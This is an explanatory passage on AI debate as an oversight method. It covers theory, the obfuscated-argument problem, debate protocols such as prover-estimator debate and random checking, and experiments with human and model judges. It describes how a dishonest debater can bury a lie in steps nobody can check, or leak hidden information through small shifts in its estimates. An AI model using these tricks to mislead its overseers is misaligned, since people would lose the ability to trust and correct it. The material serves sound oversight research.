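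The judge cannot manage with reading much less than this. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can read from fewer than $2^\ell$ different bit positions across all possible debates. If the right answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, each of them must be among these positions, so $\ell$ must be at least about $\log_2 n$. Letting the judge toss coins and be wrong a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

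Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that figure is the minimum. If the judge's calculation needed $n^2$ gates, their method would use about 43 bits. A larger limitation is that only the judge saves work, since Alice must write out the entire calculation and Bob must find the bad gate. Everyone also has to know the judge's circuit, and nobody can write one down for a human judge. The paper leaves open whether the judge would still save work if it were an opaque language model or if the debaters had limited computing power.

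The inequality also connects debate to the old problem in computer science of proving that a particular task requires a large circuit. If judges had to read at least $\log_2 n + 6$ bits to settle some question, any circuit for it would need at least $8n$ gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out that proving this for an explicit problem in NP would be a breakthrough, because the best lower bound they knew was about $5n$.

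That comparison is out of date. In November 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved that checking whether all the items in a list are different takes a circuit larger than any fixed multiple of $n$. The result was a step in a paper about matrix multiplication, and *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed its importance. The original computer-checked proof covered a related kind of network, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) supplied a checked proof of the step from there to ordinary circuits. The new bound is of order $n(\log n)^\eta$, where $\eta$ is positive but nobody has worked out its value. Beating it through debate would now require showing that the judge must read more than roughly $\log_2 n + \eta \log_2 \log_2 n$ bits.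 The new bound does not show that any debate needs more reading, since a problem can require a large circuit and still have a low DQC.

### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies, and did not expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes optimal play, but they knew of no theory that guarantees self-play will settle on it, and good but imperfect play might not be honest. They described a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so one can start lying again and win.

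It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Alice can easily add up 1,024 numbers, but she could not easily count the primes in an exponentially large range. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this assumption too strong, because a dishonest debater can break an easy problem into parts so hard that an honest opponent cannot find the flaw.

Finally, the judge has to answer the small question at the end correctly, since an error there lets the dishonest debater win. That question can still be hard. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. One debater says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the debate narrows to a single inference full of terms the judge has never seen. The judge might manage to check the form of the inference without understanding the terms, but Irving and colleagues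 expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on this.

The theorem shows that for each problem there is a judge with whom honest play wins, but it does not guarantee that honest play wins with the judge available in practice.

The halving method also fails for random processes, because a debater can choose a favourable outcome at every step. Suppose Alice simulates a thousand tosses of a fair coin and reports a thousand heads. Bob can challenge any single toss, but heads is a plausible result for each one. He might do better by pointing to the overall count, but Irving and colleagues doubted that such clear evidence always exists, and left the problem open.

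### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

In the table, Bob's first lie forces him to tell nine more about subtotals and one about a number the judge can look up, while Alice only has to report what she knows. Irving and colleagues informally played a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. They similarly found it extremely difficult to lie. In their illustration, the honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green, and says it is a blade of grass. But then there should be more green above or below it, so the liar needs another story.

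Lies are easier to catch if the liar cannot revise them. In a small test with handwritten digits, an AI judge saw only six pixels. The honest side won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and 74.4% when it did not have to. The honest side also needs an opponent of similar ability, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that the honest side cannot refute. Self-play provides an equal opponent by using the same model for both sides.

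All these games end in something the judge can see for itself. If two debaters disagree about how a coin landed and nobody can show the coin, the liar has as good a chance of winning as the honest debater. Go also favours the honest side, because the rules determine who won, but *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* concedes that few problems come in the form of a two-player game.

Many real questions depend on a lot of weak evidence rather than one decisive fact. Alice could summarise the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of the summary. This works when the pieces simply add up, as the numbers in the table do, but Irving and colleagues were unsure whether it works when the pieces combine in more complicated ways. A debater with a losing case also has a reason to make the debate confusing, just as a Go player who is behind may start a large, risky fight. Graded scores could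 discourage this by penalising a bad defeat more than a narrow one, but the judge would then have to decide how badly the loser lost.

The judge's existing beliefs can help the liar too. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a false answer that the judge finds natural may survive a sound objection. The objection may even rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues inferred from the PSPACE result that, above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. They did not know whether people are above that level, and suggested majority votes among several judges, better instructions and training in case people are not.

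## Arguments nobody can refute, and debate rules designed to prevent them

In the debate about the table of numbers, Alice could find Bob's error because she knew every subtotal. A dishonest debater can keep an opponent from finding the error by splitting a false claim into many steps so that neither debater can tell which step is false. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and reported that they had no fix for it. Later debate rules deal with the problem but have drawbacks.

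### How a flaw disappears

Barnes and Christiano's team had been testing debate with people, who argued about physics problems, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string, before judges who found such problems hard. The team changed the rules to stop several tricks that dishonest debaters used. To stop debaters from dodging questions, the new rules required them to state definite claims and argue about one of them. Debaters also made vague statements and decided later what they meant, so the rules let the opponent cross-examine a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. Since a person can't be copied, a teammate who had read only up to that point could stand in. Obfuscated arguments still worked under the improved rules.

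To build an argument nobody can refute, the debater picks a related statement that has about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, asserts it, and argues that it supports the answer. Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic, where "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, because "A implies F" is false if A is true and "A" is false otherwise, but nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true.

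A variant of the same trick repeatedly splits every assertion in two. A true assertion yields two true ones, and a false assertion yields one true and one false. If the first assertion is false, ten rounds produce 1,024 assertions, of which only one is false.

Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. Some of the honest physics arguments already had around 30 steps when less than half of the argument was written out, and an error in any one of many steps could have undermined the whole. A dishonest opponent can therefore claim, as an honest critic of an obfuscated argument would, that there is probably a mistake somewhere but it is hard to find. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly in the dishonest one too. The evidence for this comes from a few examples worked through by a small team, which had not systematically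 tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

The problem doesn't contradict the PSPACE result, which assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose the question is whether a number with several hundred digits is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong, but to choose the right range he would have to factor the number, which a real debater doesn't have the computing power to do.

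Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These conclusions have a proof that a polynomial-time judge could check alone, using coin tosses, so most of the opponent's theoretical benefit is lost. They did not think the prime number example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard, so his failure to find a factor means little. In the physics arguments, they saw nothing comparable that would alert the judge.

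They also doubted that asking for clearer arguments would help. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in many answers without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts and models may both rely on instincts learned from many examples.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob then names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This works like the cross-examination of a circuit, except that the analysis also counts the debaters' own work. Bob can find a bad step by going through the steps one at a time and predicting what the judge would say about each.

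If the argument has $T$ steps, the honest debater needs at most on the order of $T \log T$ operations, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is.

Human judgements vary, so a second version of the rules uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. She has to estimate what share of people would agree that the study has the flaw, say three quarters. If Bob disputes her estimate, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

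This version works only if the argument tolerates small errors. If every probability in it shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most $K$ times as much. The number of ratings grows with $K^2$, so in an argument of a million steps the judge saves work only if $K$ is well below 1,000. Even a fixed number of ratings can be large. The published rules require $192 \times (150K)^2 \times \ln 100$ ratings of the disputed step, or about 20 million even if $K$ is 1.

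Because the judge tolerates small errors, Alice can also shift her estimates slightly to reveal information about an unrelated matter and still win, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) showed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Each shift reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The main drawback is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a model that has learned a quick way to solve a problem from its training data. A version of that method that people could check might be as long as the training data, too long for Alice to write out. She could instead write a short argument that relies on the models to judge its steps, and expand only the step that Bob disputes. But there may be some steps that neither debater can judge, which would make obfuscation possible again.

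The same post explores a possible solution, in which Bob tests Alice on similar questions whose answers he secretly knows. In the prime number example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range, and he could then prove it if she lied. This works only if Bob can make up such questions and Alice can't tell them from real ones. For some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, producing even one example with a known solution is as hard as solving the puzzle.

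### Betting against the other side's probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, Bob can win without finding the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks the subclaim whose estimate she thinks is most wrong and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim in turn, and they repeat these steps until they reach a subclaim that the judge rules on.

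Suppose Bob thinks a subclaim is 90% likely and Alice bets that this is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. If Bob's 90% is accurate, her expected gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

Alice can profit only if she knows something that Bob's estimate leaves out. The judge settles the last bet. Bob's estimates for the next set of subclaims settle each earlier bet, so Alice also profits if she can predict how he will contradict himself.

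Now suppose Alice obfuscates. She gives ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives every subclaim a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with his view that her conclusion is false, and Alice has no profitable bet because she doesn't know which subclaim is false. Her initial reward is also lower, because it depends on how likely Bob thinks her answer is to be right.

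But Bob can say the same about an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she can bet that 90% is too low, but she gains only 0.1. If Bob does this again at the next split, his estimates are off by only 0.01, and after that by 0.001. Eventually an honest Alice gains so little that training can hardly distinguish her from a dishonest one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For a chain of ten steps that must all be true, $\rho$ is 10. If a claim needs most published studies to support it and two thirds do, $\rho$ is about 4, however many studies there are.

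The stakes rise by a factor of $\rho$ in each round, so that Alice gains more when Bob finally contradicts himself or the judge than she lost earlier. With $d$ rounds of splitting, an honest Alice who can answer all her subclaims and has a stable argument earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average. If she has only fragile arguments, she can lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake, and the guarantee against dishonest arguments does not require stability.

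That guarantee holds on average over many questions. Bob's 90% can still be badly wrong about a particular question, so Alice may get away with a false answer there. The guarantee also depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds as well as possible. For every strategy Alice might commit to, Bob has a response that keeps her winnings from lies low, but he may need a different response if she changes strategy. In training, Bob would need several updates for each of Alice's to keep up.

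The theorem guarantees that Alice answers at least 95% of questions correctly at equilibrium when $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$ only if she lacks a stable argument on at most about one question in 25,600. The same limit applies to questions where she can't answer her own subclaims. Bob also has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims, and for 99 subclaims there are $2^{99}$, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$. The guarantee is therefore practical only if each split produces a few subclaims. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. It constructs his estimates using a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the true answers.

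The original proof also contained a mistake in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and joined as co-authors on the July 2026 version.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried training small language models on reading-comprehension questions, with rules based on these. In the smallest model, with one billion parameters, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn, but the experiment cannot rule out weak models or unreliable rewards as the cause. It also does not test the defence against obfuscation, since it used short arguments and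 did not measure obfuscation.

### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the bets. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. She loses at once if her answers don't support the claim. If the claim depends too much on a few subclaims, Bob can object and win. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and Alice splits that one. After $d$ splits, the judge rules on the last claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

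Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance (slightly more than 1 in 4) of exposing her, even if he doesn't know which papers she is wrong about.

If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one error is enough to overturn it. A random check may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding that error, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

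Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask. Call a set $B$ of subclaims critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

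$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every critical set } B$$

When Alice says 66 papers support the claim, every critical set includes at least 17 of them, so Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. When she says 50, each supporting paper is critical by itself and needs a weight of 1, so $\rho$ is 50. $\rho$ is also the smallest number for which the argument is $\rho$-stable, so the new rules accept the same arguments as prover-estimator debate.

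Bob picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's claim is false, the subclaims she is wrong about form a critical set, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least $1/\rho$. The debate then continues with another false claim. After $d$ splits, the probability that the judge is looking at a false claim is at least

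$$\frac{1}{\rho} \times \frac{1}{\rho} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{\rho} = \rho^{-d}$$

Alice still gets away with a lie in most debates, so Bob has to repeat the debate about $\rho^d$ times to have a good chance of catching her. If $\rho$ is 4 and there are three levels, $4^3 = 64$ debates give him at least a 63% chance, and 192 debates give him at least a 95% chance. If every split produces 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the bottom level would take $99^3 = 970{,}299$ checks.

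| Alice's argument at each level | $\rho$ | $\rho^3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of 99 subclaims are true, and a majority is enough | About 4 | 64 |
| 50 of 99 subclaims are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 subclaims are true, and all are necessary | 99 | 970,299 |

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy, meaning that it works whatever the other debater does. An honest Alice with a sufficiently robust argument wins every debate. An honest Bob only needs to calculate the weights and repeat the debate often enough, without adapting to how Alice lies. The guarantee holds for each question separately, so Alice can't benefit from lying about a few questions while being honest about the rest. They expect training towards a dominant-strategy equilibrium to be more stable than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they report no experiments.

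The proof treats the judge's verdict on the last claim as correct by definition. If the judge randomly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 192 debates, so a single loss would no longer show that she had lied. Bob would have to show that she lost more often than the judge's errors could explain. With larger values of $\rho^d$, even rare random errors would hide the extra losses. Systematic errors are worse, because Alice can put her lies where the judge will miss them.

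### Why better rules would not be much cheaper

Li and colleagues also proved that no debate rules can do much better if they treat human judgement as a black box, which the debaters can consult but not look inside. No matter how Bob and the judge spread their checks over the subclaims, some critical set gets at most $1/\rho$ of the checks, and Alice's errors may be in that set. The same is true at each level, so the errors at the bottom may get only $1/\rho^d$ of the checks.

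Bob and the judge together therefore need at least $0.9\rho^d$ checks to be right 95% of the time, or 58 checks if $\rho^d$ is 64. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument in advance, provided that the questions at the bottom are all different. The bound applies to each question individually. If even the most robust way of arguing for an answer has a sensitivity of $\rho$ at every split, new rules cannot greatly reduce the number of checks that argument needs.

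A similar limit appears without a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents ways for a judge to check a computation by questioning a single untrusted model. One method works if the answer would stay the same after a small share of the human judgements changed. The paper cites a proof that no such method can work efficiently for every computation that relies on a black box, because if the answer depends on every judgement being right, the judge may have to check them all.

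Examining how the black box computes its answers would get around these limits. The proof that a single prover can handle all of PSPACE does this, but Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement. They suggest looking for a weaker assumption about human judgement, or for rules that use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### Which arguments are too fragile

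A long mathematical proof is the clearest case. If a proof has 1,000 steps and every step is necessary, one wrong step invalidates it and $\rho$ is 1,000. Splitting the proof into ten parts, each part into ten sections and each section into ten steps lowers $\rho$ to 10 but raises $d$ to 3, so verification still takes $10^3 = 1{,}000$ checks. Legal contracts can be just as fragile, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

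Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Software falls in between, because one bug can break a program, but Alice can supply many tests so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any single one.

Many real arguments are robust at one level and fragile at the next. Two thirds of the papers on a question may support a claim, but each paper's result may depend on ten things all being right, such as the choice of participants and the measurements. If each of those ten again has the support of two thirds of the evidence for it, a random check exposes a lie with a probability of at least

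$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{160}$$

The fragile level makes checking ten times as expensive, which may still be affordable. Several such levels in a row would not be.

Chen and colleagues think people could make many tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote would not remove systematic errors, though. Barnes and Christiano were more pessimistic in 2020. They expected debate to work only for arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and they believed many important decisions have no such argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is still an open question how often stable arguments exist in practice.

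## Whether reading a debate makes judges more accurate

The proofs about debate apply to ideal debaters and a judge who gets the last small question right. Researchers have tested real judges in experiments that involve no training. The debaters are people or existing models, the judge reads what they wrote, and the experimenters count how often the judge picks the right answer.

### Debates about a hidden story

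In the first experiments, reading arguments did not make people more accurate. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people hard questions about long texts and showed them one or two turns of argument for competing answers.

Michael and colleagues had more success the next year with debates about a story that the judge knew only from the debaters' quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy with a lone expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the errors in consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent can quote in a debate.

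In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Model judges who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 48% of the time, and debate raised this to 76%. For human judges, the figures were 60% and 88%. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, because they agreed with those consultants more often whether or not the consultants were right.

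Hiding the text from judges may make debate look more useful than it would be on other tasks. Suppose the question is whether a sailor in the story deserted out of fear or because of a quarrel. A judge who has not read the story can only guess, and one quoted sentence about the quarrel may be enough to answer the question. The debate has given the judge a missing fact rather than help with checking difficult reasoning. In Khan's experiments, debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves.

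Also in 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton extended the tests to maths, coding, logic and questions about images, where judges could see everything the debaters saw. The judges were language models weaker than the debaters. Debate still made judges more accurate than consultancy did, but by a smaller margin than when the text was hidden from them. It did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

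Recchia and colleagues point out that debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy in the tests where the stronger model chose which answer to defend. Judges did better with debate when the model had chosen the wrong answer, and worse when it had chosen the right one.

### Code and logic puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole task. A model called the proposer writes a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

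The experimenters used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. They could check programs by running them, and puzzle answers by comparing them with the correct grid.

A judge can seem accurate on such tasks by approving everything. If 60 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all 100, it is right 60% of the time but has provided no information. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a measure called macro-F1. For the verdict "correct", the F1 score is

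$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of right solutions the judge approves, $FP$ is the number of wrong solutions it approves, and $FN$ is the number of right solutions it rejects. The same formula gives a score for the verdict "incorrect", with right and wrong solutions swapped and approvals and rejections swapped. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge that approves everything gets 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

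| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (proposer, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | How often the judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
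| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly made judges more accurate in three of the five pairings and made no statistically significant difference in the other two. The figures for checking come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

The gain from debate for the larger Qwen pair depends on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better under consultancy and the gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable figure. They did not repeat the logic experiments with simpler instructions, so those gains might shrink too.

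Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right solutions as before. This is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right solutions would be, because approving a wrong solution does more harm.

### When a critic helps

Every debater in this experiment was better at checking solutions than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems and scored 76% to 91% at checking solutions. Debate failed in two pairings despite this advantage.

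Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after a debate was within three points of the critic's. When shown only the solution, the gpt-oss judge was already slightly better than its critic, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge, so neither judge had much to gain. The gpt-oss judge also did far less checking when a critic was present, and reported the critic's disagreement as testimony.

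Five pairings cannot show whether both conditions are necessary, because the two unsuccessful pairings met neither. The successful judges may also have relied on the critic more than their high rates of checking suggest. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post updated in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that for the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They suspect the judge was mostly rubber-stamping the critic's view, though problems that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too.

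If so, developers who trusted the critic could get much of the benefit by using its verdict directly. This critic was free to agree with a correct solution and nobody had asked it to mislead, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well a judge would handle a critic that is trying to deceive it.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In the theory of debate, each further exchange narrows the dispute and lets the judge decide harder questions. A judge may not need further exchanges to identify a faulty program, because one input on which it fails is enough to prove the fault. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

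Julian Michael, who led the 2023 story debates, commented on the post that the method is not adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". He also objected that a judge scores better on macro-F1 if it approves and rejects in balanced proportions, even if it is guessing. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this could explain only about one point of the 14-point gain on code. Plain accuracy also rose in the successful pairings, by about 8 points on code and 11 on logic.

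The updated post adds three pairings on olympiad-style maths problems, again scored by macro-F1:

| Proposer and critic, judge | Solution only | Full consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

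The judge was more accurate with full debate than with full consultancy in all three pairings, though the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest models. But in two of the three, the judge did at least as well when it saw only the solution as it did with full debate. The proposer's defence had persuaded the judge to approve more wrong solutions, and the critic at most reversed this effect. Debate can therefore beat consultancy because consultancy made the judge less accurate.

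The judge and critic in each of these pairings came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues have not yet reported results with mixed families.

### People who already have an opinion

The judges in the 2023 story debates began with no strong opinion about the answer, but a real overseer often will have one, if only because the model under review is usually right.

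Recchia and colleagues tested people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on surgery, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. All of them could question the model before giving a final answer, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The cases that matter most for oversight are those where the model was wrong, and in these cases people who had read both arguments were more accurate. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

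In the second study, 106 people answered 48 questions each. They read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This was true even of a group who could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. People may have become more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. Half of the participants also received a list of questions the model had written for them to research, but they were no more accurate than the rest (73% against 74%). Ten other people who did the research without AI help were also right 73% of the time, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main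 study.

Recchia and colleagues caution that these results concern simple methods and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. The bias could still affect a debate if the judge can guess which side the model would take. For example, someone judging a debate about whether a highly capable model is safe may expect the model to say that it is, and so start out inclined to agree.

In 2025, Rahman and colleagues studied how judges' existing beliefs affect debate, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They compared judges who held mainstream views with sceptics, and found that debate worked better than consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with ten less familiar topics, including nuclear fusion and molecules that are mirror images of those found in living things.

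Each participant judged one debate or one consultancy. Participants first stated a general belief about the topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false. Next they either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, or, in a consultancy, questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements. Then they chose again. About half of the participants began with a false general belief.

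| Group | People | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with a final question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the 92-person debate group improved by a statistically significant amount. The groups add up to 493 people, although the paper gives a total of 507.

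The clearest evidence for debate is that people who started with the wrong answer were more likely to switch than people who started with the right one. In the 92-person group, 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one (35%), while 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched away from it (11%). Consultancy moved people in both directions at about the same rate, with 16 of 39 switching to the right answer (41%) and 18 of 41 to the wrong one (44%). It also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger rise than debate produced.

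The overall accuracy figures are less convincing. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so part of its improvement may be regression to the mean, and 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The significance tests compare the same people's accuracy before and after, rather than comparing debate with consultancy. With groups this small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy between the two could easily be due to chance.

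### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues also had eight language models judge the debates. Without any instructions about what to believe, the five proprietary models were already right 85% to 93% of the time. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The changes for the other six were not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell after both debate and consultancy.

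These models had few errors to correct, so the researchers also instructed them to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. Debate helped the other models, however. Across both kinds of belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%.

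The paper's title is too sweeping, because some of the weaker models did correct their judgements. The failures are also hard to interpret. Under the belief instructions, the judge had to answer from a certain perspective but abandon it if the debate contained good enough reasons, so a judge that kept a false belief may only have been following the first half of its instructions.

### Panels of judges

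Carro and colleagues regrouped 216 of their participants into 72 panels of three people who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% after, the highest accuracy people reached under any method. These are new calculations on the same people's answers, so they do not independently confirm that debate works.

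Weighting helped because people who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. After discussion with other people, by contrast, average confidence rose from 66 to 71 but accuracy did not improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Voting did not produce a statistically significant improvement in language models' accuracy. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with a mixture of true and false beliefs, went from 50.5% to 53.8%, and panels of seven did not do significantly better. Making the copies discuss the question until they agreed lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

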